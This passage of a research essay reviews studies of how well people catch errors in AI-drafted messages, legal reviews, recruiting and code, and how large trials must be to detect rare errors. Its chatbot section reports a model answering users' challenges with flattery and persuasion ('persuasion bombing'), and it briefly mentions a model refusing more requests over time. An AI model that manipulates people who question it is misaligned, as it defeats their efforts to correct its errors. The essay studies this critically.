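Seeded errors can be easier to find than natural ones. If a researcher changes a price from $140 to $410 in one line of a quotation, the total no longer adds up, and a reviewer may notice without opening the price list. A language model that misreads the price may go on to calculate the total from it, which leaves nothing inconsistent to notice. Fox and colleagues had a related difficulty when they removed facts from clinical notes. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by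 other language models, mostly because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. A test that used only the successful deletions would contain too few of the facts that real notes repeat. (The bias can also run the other way, if researchers plant only very subtle mistakes to keep the test from being too easy.)

Tests also tend to contain many more errors than real work does. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every fifth draft has a reason to keep looking, but might start to skim after reading two hundred sound drafts. Testing people at a realistic error rate takes much more reviewing, however. Estimating a detection rate to within ten percentage points requires about 100 errors, so if 2% of drafts contain an error, people would have to review 5,000 drafts.

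### Physicians and AI-drafted messages

More than 100 health systems use AI to help physicians answer messages from patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation of this work that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies and could edit them before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

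PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed two thirds of the flawed AI-drafted messages on average. At least 13 missed each of the four errors, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Only one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

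The study had few physicians and few errors, so these rates are imprecise. Five of 20 physicians noticed the problem in the ketoacidosis case, and the 95% confidence interval for that detection rate runs from about 11% to 47%. The study also had no group that wrote replies without AI. Some physicians might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without it, and the study can't show how many.

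It is also unclear whether physicians would do better or worse with real patients. They might read more carefully when somebody's health depends on the reply. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, physicians in real pilot projects seldom used AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. That is encouraging, although a physician can shorten a reply without checking its medical content. On the other hand, Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians in the simulation became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, even though more than a fifth contained a serious error. If so, physicians would probably be even less vigilant with a tool that made a serious error in one reply out of a hundred.

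### Does better AI make people check less?

An earlier experiment with recruiters made this idea well known. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts from a simple model. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good enough to interview. She can follow the AI's recommendation at no cost, or study the application herself, which always leads to the right decision but costs her effort. She values a correct decision at 1 and the effort at C. After seeing the recommendation, she thinks the candidate is good with probability P. Following the AI is then worth P or 1 − P to her, whichever is larger, and studying the application is worth 1 − C. She will therefore study it only if

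C < P < 1 − C

Suppose C, the effort of studying an application, is 0.1. If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85 and studying the application is worth 0.90, so the recruiter studies every application and makes no mistakes. If the company buys a better AI that is right 92% of the time, following it is worth 0.92, so she stops studying applications and 8% of her decisions are wrong. She is better off because she saved more effort than she lost in accuracy, but her employer may not be. In this model, people stop checking because it is no longer worth the effort, not because they are foolish or lazy, and an employer could change that by penalizing mistakes more heavily.

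To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's math skills and asked the recruiters to select candidates for those skills alone, so he could check their decisions against the test results. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The recruiters learned whether their decisions were correct on the first 12 applications. The main analysis uses the other 32, for which they got no feedback. The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages for the group without AI.

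| Accuracy of the AI | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds more per application than everybody else, which is strong evidence that a tool's quality affects how much effort people make. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those without AI, so the experiment shows that a mediocre tool made people work harder, but it doesn't show that a good one made them work less than they would have without AI.

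The result for accuracy is much weaker. The recruiters with the weaker AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% tool, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They did better on a second measure, which also took their confidence into account, but that difference was only borderline significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but they overrode good advice and were right only about 74% of the time. He also notes that the instructions described the better tool more favorably, which could have changed how people used it. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate.

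These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as proof that better AI leads to worse decisions. The task also fit poorly with the theoretical model, which assumes that effort always reveals the truth. A résumé contains only hints of how good somebody is at mathematics, so studying it for longer may not help. In a report with sources, a reviewer can often find out whether a figure is right by checking it, so skipping the check is more likely to reduce accuracy.

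### How an average hides lost corrections

A much larger study measured separately how people did on questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 questions with known answers from 416 people hired online. They judged, for example, whether a plan for a household robot was safe, whether an AI had lied in a conversation, or whether statements about a country's customs were true. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each question.

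Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short rationale. Another group worked with Google's Gemini, which broke the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. People in this group could change Gemini's answers, and they answered the remaining parts themselves.

Overall accuracy was 62.5% for people alone, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's breakdown. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, however, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. The published percentages can be converted into correct answers per 1,000 questions:

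| Who answered | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, on Sonnet's results | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| People alone, on Gemini's results | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| People with Gemini's breakdown | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people gained 48 correct answers where the model was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, a net loss of eight answers in a thousand. The help coincided with a loss of more than 40% of their useful corrections. This matters to a manager who employs people to catch the AI's mistakes, but she could miss it if she looked only at the total. With Gemini, the last column shows a modest gain, although people corrected about 40% fewer of the model's mistakes.

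The table also shows why over-reliance is hard to measure. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people with its suggestions answered 79% incorrectly, but people alone answered 63% incorrectly because many of these questions were hard for everybody. Only the difference of 16 percentage points could be due to over-reliance. The Boston Consulting Group memo study could separate over-reliance from the difficulty of the task because it had a group without AI, but the study of physicians could not.

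Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused these changes. They collected the answers for each kind of help in separate rounds of recruitment and have no record of random assignment, so they call the comparison observational. The people in one round may have been more careful than those in another.

The advice also differed from the answers used to sort the questions. "Wrong" in the table means the model was wrong when the researchers tested it by itself. For two of the eight sets of questions, the model could search the web in that test but not when it was helping people. On one of those sets, which asked for facts, accuracy was 26 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions than without them. Some of the lost corrections may therefore come from poorer advice rather than from people trusting it too much.

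More direct evidence that people had trouble rejecting wrong suggestions comes from cases where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. When people chose from the list in these cases, they picked the right answer only 11% of the time on the questions about lying and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a person had preferred, both worse than chance. Nobody had told them which answer Sonnet preferred, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answers came with better rationales, or the same features of the question misled both the model and the people.

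When people reviewed detailed plans for household robots without help, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones. With help, they recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method, but they were also less likely to reject safe plans. Whether the help improved their reviews overall depends on how much worse it is to carry out an unsafe plan than to reject a safe one.

### Court files with natural errors

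In Worledge and colleagues' randomized study of debt collection cases, AI assistance made law students faster and more accurate. Debt buyers had made the errors in real court papers, so the study avoids the problem that seeded errors may be unrealistic. All 66 students had 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney, and then each reviewed 12 cases with or without the AI assistant.

The published results can be restated as detection and false-alarm rates. Each group completed 204 reviews.

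| What the court should have done | Reviews with such a defect | Detection rate, without and with AI | False-alarm rate, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse judgment | 11 | 73% and 82% | 18% and 9% |
| Reduce the amount | 18 | 61% and 94% | 7% and 9% |
| Ask for amended papers | 44 | 86% and 89% | 31% and 18% |

Students with AI were no worse at detecting any kind of defect, but the evidence that they were better is weak. For the most serious defects, detection rose from 73% to 82%, which means they found nine instead of eight. Only the defects that should have reduced the amount show a larger change, from 11 found to 17. Most of the additional correct decisions came about because students with AI were less likely to reject papers that were in order. That is still valuable, because a mistaken rejection wastes the court's and the company's time.

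The time limit may also have contributed. Students had ten minutes per case, and the software marked any requirement they had not reached as satisfied. Slow students would therefore have missed defects in requirements they never checked, and this would have happened less often in the faster group with AI. The gain would be just as real in a busy court, but it would come from having more time rather than better judgement.

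Worledge and colleagues also examined the cases where the assistant was wrong. Students with AI corrected most of its mistakes. They accepted some that students without AI had avoided, so this study found over-reliance too, but they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

### What could explain the different results

One large difference is how often the AI was right. In the court study, the assistant's accuracy ranged from 87% to 98% depending on the legal requirement, with an average of about 93%. Sonnet was right on only 65% of the questions in the other study, because Shi and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that models found difficult. The change in people's overall accuracy is

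share of questions the AI gets right × gain on those questions − share it gets wrong × loss on those questions

With Sonnet's suggestions, people gained 7.3 percentage points where the model was right and lost 16.1 where it was wrong. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, so the overall change was 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or about −0.8 points. If the same people had gained and lost at these rates with an assistant that was right 93% of the time, the change would have been 0.93 × 7.3 − 0.07 × 16.1, or about +5.7 points. The law students' accuracy rose by 5.3 points on the average requirement.

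The close match is partly a coincidence, since the law students were much more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve. But the calculation shows that a more accurate AI can turn a small loss into a clear gain even if people don't catch a larger share of its mistakes. So an improvement in average accuracy is weak evidence that people are checking well.

The court assistant also highlighted the passages behind its verdicts, which made them quick to check. For each requirement, its software had a language model pick out relevant quotations and tables from the file. The software then searched the original documents for each passage and discarded any it could not find. The model wrote its verdict only after this search. The people who used Sonnet's suggestions received reasons but no link to a source, and a wrong answer can come with plausible reasons. Shi and colleagues cite work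 by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

Citations probably help most when a single passage answers the question. Students with AI made about half as many mistakes on the debtor's address and the date of the last payment as those without it. To check who owned the debt, students had to reason across several documents, and both groups found only three of six defects. A genuine quotation also can't show that a document is missing from the file.

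The reviewers also differed. The law students had just learned the rules they were applying, while many people in the larger study were answering questions on unfamiliar subjects. Any of these differences could have mattered, and neither study tested them separately. Researchers could isolate the effect of citations by randomly assigning reviewers to see the same verdicts with or without them, then reporting how often each group caught the AI's mistakes. For now, the assistant's accuracy is enough to explain most of the difference in the averages. The citations are a plausible but less certain explanation for why the students still caught most of its errors.

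### Challenging the chatbot

A worker who doubts an AI's answer may ask the chatbot about it instead of checking the sources. In a Harvard study of Boston Consulting Group professionals, this often did not lead to a correction. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the more the consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong, the more the model's replies used persuasive techniques such as flattery. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". Axios doesn't report how often the consultants gave in, so its account doesn't show how many errors went uncaught as a result.

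Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how often such arguments succeed. In their main experiments, people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. For some people it argued for the correct answer in the early conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one.

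People could not tell from the conversations alone which model to trust. When they weren't told the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one with a record of good advice persuaded them 38% of the time. When they were told, the rate fell to 21% for the model that had been wrong and rose to 67% for the one that had been right. Conversations were more persuasive than a bare statement of the model's answer.

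These rates would not apply directly to office work, because ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to defend wrong answers. The questions were also difficult. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right when choosing between two options, so most people had little knowledge to help them resist. An accountant discussing her own company's figures should be harder to persuade. But the result without feedback is a serious concern for office work, where a worker who accepts a wrong figure may never find out it was wrong.

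Looking for outside information doesn't always help people catch mistakes either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people check long answers from GPT-4 by doing research online. Participants' confidence in the answers rose after the research, even when the answers were wrong. People who already believe an answer may look for pages that support it and give less weight to those that don't. Such open-ended research is different from checking a quotation against its source.

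In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that the model was usually but not always right. The model, GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants had to read its arguments for both possible answers before they could chat with it. This improved their accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but gave no significant advantage overall. The method might still be useful to a company that mainly wants to catch serious AI mistakes, but this evidence gives no reason to adopt it for the sake of higher average accuracy.

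Employers could also supply some of the missing feedback by putting a few deliberate errors into drafts that staff review every week and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. They would have to make sure that no flawed draft leaves the office. The company could then measure how often its own staff catch errors in its own documents, and reviewers could learn how far to trust the tool. The exercise would also show them that somebody cares whether they check. Axios cites a March 2026 paper in which the main reason service workers failed to check AI-generated content was that nobody paid attention to the errors.

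## Missing workers, missing tasks and errors too rare to see

Researchers can randomize properly, grade the work blind and still miss a change in quality. The workers or tasks that AI affects most may never enter the trial, the control group may secretly use AI, or serious errors may be so rare that hardly any appear in the sample.

### METR's second trial with developers

In August 2025, METR began a new trial to update its finding from earlier that year that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. As before, the developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

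Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger and calls its data very weak evidence of their size.

The main reason is that more developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running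 also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the published data to explore how much the missing work could change the measured saving. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. If half of all the work was missing and it resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall saving would be about 20% instead of the measured 6%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large saving, so the 20% is an illustration, not an estimate.

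Some developers also told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. METR doesn't say whether these increased or decreased when AI was allowed. The two groups of tasks may therefore have produced somewhat different work, which makes even the time comparison harder to interpret.

### What the missing work does to a comparison of quality

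In METR's study, some developers refused to work without AI and others held back tasks, so these people and tasks were missing before random assignment. The comparison among the remaining tasks is still fair, but it covers a narrower range of work. The study probably underestimates how much AI speeds up work, because developers held back tasks where they expected AI to help most. The direction of any bias in quality is unclear, because people who refuse to work without AI may be the most skilled at directing it or the least likely to check its code.

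Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. She submits 60 to a trial, all ones where AI helps little, and 4% of them end up with a defect whether or not she uses AI. She holds back the other 40, where AI would write nearly all the code and raise the share with defects from 4% to 9%. The trial would find no effect on quality, but across all 100 tasks AI would raise the share with defects from 4% to 6%.

Unfinished tasks distort the comparison more because they go missing after assignment, and mostly from one group. Suppose AI has no effect on defects, and each group has 50 easy tasks with a defect rate of 2% and 50 hard ones with a rate of 10%. Developers with AI finish everything, and 6% of their work is defective. Developers without AI abandon 20 of the hard tasks, and 4 of the remaining 80 (5%) are defective. AI now seems to have made the work slightly worse. Better grading can't fix this, because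 the abandoned tasks left no work to grade. If they had been finished, the defect rate without AI could have been anywhere from 4% (if all 20 were sound) to 24% (if all 20 were defective).

Dropouts bias the results less if they leave before they know their group. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 21 physicians in Kyoto to write hospital documents from scratch or by editing AI drafts. Four withdrew for lack of time, but their assignment can't have been the reason, because physicians learned it only when they logged in to start. Withholding the assignment until the start wouldn't have worked for METR, whose developers could abandon a task after learning that they had to do it without AI.

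METR is considering several other designs. It could set the tasks itself, so that developers couldn't pick them and researchers could write tests or an answer key in advance, but the work would be less realistic. It could run shorter trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, though METR expects that even more people would then refuse to take part.

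METR also plans to use questionnaires, which don't require anyone to work without AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed before. A single figure for value also combines how much people produce with how good it is.

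### Control groups that use AI anyway

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. One expected the control group to cheat much more than in a drug trial, because anybody with an internet connection can open a chatbot, while patients probably can't get hold of the drug.

Suppose 4% of deliverables contain a serious error when people use AI, and 2% when they don't. If 30% of the control group secretly use AI, and it affects their work in the same way, the control group's error rate will be 2.6%, and the measured difference will shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.4. Secret AI use also hides benefits, but it is particularly misleading when researchers want to show that quality held up, because poor enforcement makes the two groups look more alike.

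The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested blocking websites, lending people restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and paying people in ways that reward following the rules. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty. These admissions help researchers estimate how common cheating was, but excluding everyone who confesses can create a new bias. If people turned to AI because they found the task hard, those left in the control group will be better at it than average.

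### Models that change and models that age

The AI may change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues in an interview that a publicly available model had started refusing more requests since an experiment was planned. If everyone with AI gets an update at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result combines two versions of the AI. For example, if the error rate is 5% in the first half of the study and 1% in the second half, after an update, the 3% average is wrong for both versions. Researchers can avoid this if the developer agrees to keep one version available until the study ends.

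The model may also be old by the time the results are published. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) compared the publication dates of medical studies with the release date of the newest model each study named. The median gap was 21 months for randomized trials and three months for preprints, which researchers publish before peer review. Half of the trials did not specify which model version they tested.

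Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, because trials of models still in development were about as current as other studies. I don't find this convincing, because the longer a trial takes, the more likely the developer is to abandon the model before publication, which removes the trial from the comparison. Only 22 trials were left. Delay clearly matters in some cases, since Takayama and colleagues finished their experiment in March 2025 and published it in October 2026.

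Many researchers also start with a model that is already outdated. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that the median academic evaluation used models well below the best available at the time of testing, and that the gap was growing. But they had to estimate most of the testing dates, because only 18% of the full papers they examined gave one. Among papers that stated the date and tested a model with a known capability score, the gap was about a third as large.

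A study of an older model can still be useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends updating only the claims that depend on the newest models. A claim about the error rate of GPT-4 drafts is one example. A finding that people seldom check fluent drafts may stay valid longer because it is partly about human behavior. But if newer models make fewer mistakes, researchers need much larger samples to find the ones that remain.

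### How much work it takes to detect a rare error

The power of a study is the chance that it finds a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If p₁ is the error rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of pieces of work needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 pieces per group. The last column below uses a stricter threshold of 0.5%, which some researchers now recommend.

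| Error rate without and with AI | Pieces per group at the 5% threshold | Pieces per group at the 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 330 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 1,930 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 | 7,920 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 39,900 |

AI doubles the error rate in every row, but detecting that doubling takes a sample more than a hundred times as large for the rarest errors as for the most common ones. Most of the writing and consulting experiments graded a few hundred documents per group. If METR had audited 800 tasks, split evenly between the two groups, it would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting a rise in defects from 2% to 4%. It could have reliably detected a rise only if the rate reached about 6% or more.

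These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the auditors find every error and that nobody in the control group uses AI. If the auditors find only 60% of errors, the rates they record will be 1.2% and 2.4%, and the study will need about 1,920 pieces per group instead of 1,140. If they find every error but 30% of the control group secretly use AI, it will need about 2,550.

The formula also treats every piece of work as independent, but a careless worker may make the same mistake repeatedly. If researchers randomize workers and collect m pieces from each, they have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors in work by the same person. With 20 pieces per worker and a ρ of only 0.05, the sample size nearly doubles, to about 2,220.

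### What a run of clean audits can rule out

If a manager audits 100 AI-assisted reports and finds no serious errors, the share of all reports that contain one could still be about 3%. At that rate, she would have about a 5% chance of drawing 100 clean reports (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). More generally, after n clean reports the 95% upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3/n, which is 3% for 100 reports and 0.1% for 3,000.

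In the homework experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, experts found no invented facts in 115 comments from the group with AI drafts. By the rule of three (3 / 115), up to 2.6% of such comments could still contain one. If the experts would notice only half of the invented facts, the limit doubles to 5.2%. The rule also requires a random sample, so a manager who audits only her most reliable staff learns little about the others.

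### Testing whether the loss is small enough

Researchers use a non-inferiority test to show formally that any loss of quality is smaller than a margin set in advance. They test the hypothesis that AI makes the work worse by at least that margin, and reject it if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large.

None of the experiments on writing, consulting, customer support or software described above reports such a test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one from medicine. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard breast cancer screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

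The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. They resemble escaped errors, although some of these tumours may have been undetectable at the screening. To pass, the trial had to rule out a 20% increase. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed, but interval cancers are so rare that even with more than 50,000 women in each group, the upper end of the interval was only just below the limit of 1.20.

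A trial with a smaller margin needs a much larger sample. If 2% of reports contain a serious error with or without AI, a trial with a margin of two percentage points needs about 770 reports per group for 80% power. Halving the margin to one point quadruples this to about 3,070. The mammography trial's margin, a 20% relative increase, would be 0.4 points here and require about 19,200 reports per group.

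*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives a similar rule for companies that use expert judgements to certify AI answers before releasing them. The further the answers exceed the required standard, the fewer judgements the company needs, and halving that margin roughly quadruples the number.

Researchers can also misread a non-inferiority test. *Comparison of medical history documentation efficiency and quality based on GPT-4o* compared medical records written by GPT-4o alone with records written by junior doctors. The AI's average score was 0.63 points lower, within the 5-point margin the study allowed. But the study cites a p-value above 0.05 as confirmation that the AI was not inferior. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the tested hypothesis is true. In a non-inferiority test, a high p-value means that researchers have failed to rule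 out an unacceptable loss. The AI's records may well have been good enough, but this p-value is not evidence that they were.

### The 2026 guidelines and their cost

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers most of these problems in its 33 guidelines. It recommends that researchers track who actually uses AI, for example with activity logs or screen recordings. They should first compare everyone by assigned group, whether or not they used AI, and then estimate the effect of using it. They should also report the exact model version and the dropouts in each group, and state in the abstract whether they are testing for superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority.

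For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. This reduces false positives, but it can also make a harm easier to dismiss. If errors rise with AI and the p-value is 0.02, a researcher using the stricter threshold could report "no significant difference". The guidelines reduce this danger by calling for exact p-values, confidence intervals, and a report of all harms in both groups, whether or not they are significant. In a non-inferiority test, the stricter threshold instead makes it harder to claim that quality held up.

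The guidelines also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD when there is no better estimate. At the stricter threshold and 80% power, that requires about 170 to 300 people per group. This is enough to detect a difference of that size in average grades, but with one report per person, even the larger trial would have less than a 10% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%. Researchers who care about rare errors have to calculate the sample size for them separately.

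Many teams may be unable to afford trials that meet these requirements. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that some teams will find them challenging, but rejects a reduced version because the guidelines depend on one another. It proposes shared templates, sample-size calculators and training to lower the cost.

The stricter threshold alone increases the sample by about 70%. At half an hour per audit, detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would take 1,930 hours instead of 1,140. However, the guidelines allow a less strict threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 participants per group. A preregistered trial with one report from each of 1,140 people per group would qualify. Rare errors therefore take many hours to audit mainly because they are rare, not because of the guidelines.

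METR (2026) published an account of a biology trial that cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year. The trial had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks, during which AI companies launched four new frontier models. The researcher who wrote the account considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since most costs are fixed and adding another AI model is straightforward. That argument is weaker for rare errors, because measuring them would take a thousand or more pieces of work for each model. Saving money can also damage a trial, as METR found when it cut its developers' pay.

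Companies could run much cheaper trials when they introduce a tool. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that many companies already introduce tools in stages because they can't give them to everybody at once. If they chose the order at random, as the manufacturer in the Copilot experiments did, they would get a control group at little extra cost. They would have to save finished work from both groups before the last staff got access, but auditors could check it later.

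## What checking costs and how much AI output people can oversee

When staff start using AI, they may save time but make more mistakes. Most studies report the time saved in minutes and the mistakes in grades or percentages, which makes it hard to tell whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Expressing both in minutes makes them comparable. It also helps employers decide how long to check a draft and what to do when there are more drafts than anyone can read.

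### The break-even cost of an error

Lijo proposes dividing the time a tool saves by the additional errors it lets through:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. It saves time overall only if fixing each extra error takes less than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03), or ten hours, on average.

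In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants with GPT-4 and training materials finished the memo 11.5 minutes sooner than those without AI, but gave 24.5 more wrong recommendations per hundred memos. AI therefore saved time overall only if discovering and undoing a wrong recommendation took less than 11.5 / 0.245, or about 47 minutes. For consultants with GPT-4 alone, the limit was 6.8 / 0.139, or about 49 minutes. Both limits are only a little longer than the 38 minutes it took to write the whole memo without AI. A correction that quick seems unlikely once a company has moved its budget to the wrong brand.

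The 24.5-point estimate has a confidence interval of roughly 14 to 35 points. Across that range, the break-even loss per mistake is between about 33 and 82 minutes, not counting uncertainty in the time saved. Even 82 minutes is a small loss for a mistake of this kind.

No calculation is needed when AI makes work both faster and more accurate, as it did for the law students who checked court files. If AI makes work slower but more accurate, it is worth using only when errors cost more than the break-even figure. Health economists use a similar ratio to decide whether a treatment's benefits justify its price.

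The method needs an error rate, so it doesn't work for the many studies that report only an average grade. It also relies on the average time lost per error, which a few disasters can dominate. If 99 errors waste 10 minutes each and one wastes 10,000, the average is about 110 minutes. A study that happened to miss the largest error would report an average of 10 minutes.

### How long to check a draft

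Lijo also offers a simple model of checking. It assumes that a worker searches steadily and that, if the draft contains an error, her chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an existing error. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Each further minute adds less to that chance, because the reviewer is more likely to have found the error already.

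Now suppose an error takes up 10 minutes if it is repaired before the draft goes out and 600 minutes if it isn't, so finding it saves 590 minutes. If a draft contains an error, she has about a one in five chance of finding it in the first minute of checking. If a share q of drafts contain an error, that minute saves q × 590 / 5 minutes on average, or 118q. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes only if q is above 1/118, or about 0.85%.

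Above it, she should keep checking until the share of drafts with an undetected error falls to 0.85%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, this takes 5 × ln(5 / 0.85), or about 9 minutes. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors found | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
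| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

### Why better AI may not mean fewer escaped errors

In the first three rows, the AI gets twenty times better, but the client receives as many errors as before. The worker stops checking when another minute of it is no longer worthwhile. That point depends on how much harm errors do and how hard they are to find, not on how many the draft contained at first. A better AI therefore only saves her time, until it is so reliable that she doesn't check at all.

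If errors become easier to find and κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42%. For drafts with a 5% error rate, the best checking time falls from 9 minutes to 6, and half as many errors get through.

In the model, a worker knows the AI's error rate, bears the full consequences of escaped errors and decides in advance how long to check. Each draft has at most one error that matters, every repair works, and she never mistakes a correct passage for an error. Lijo relaxed some of these assumptions. If the chance of finding an error rises or falls during the search, the share that escapes no longer stays constant. If the worker stops as soon as she finds an error, escapes are 0.60% at a 30% error rate and 0.84% at a 2% error rate, so slightly more errors escape with a better AI.

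Another assumption is that κ stays the same as the AI improves. A better model may stop making obvious mistakes and leave only subtle ones, which take longer to find. If κ doubled to 10 minutes, the threshold would double to 1.7%, and a careful worker with the better model would let through twice as many errors. None of the studies described so far measured how κ changes from one model to the next.

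The model also estimates the loss from over-reliance. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes that only 1% do. She saves about 12 minutes of checking and repairs per draft but loses about 46 to the additional errors she misses, a net loss of 34 minutes. In a study that measured only the time spent on each draft, she would appear more productive than a worker who knew the true error rate. If she overestimated the error rate tenfold instead, unnecessary checking would waste only about 7 minutes per draft.

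### When somebody else pays for the mistake

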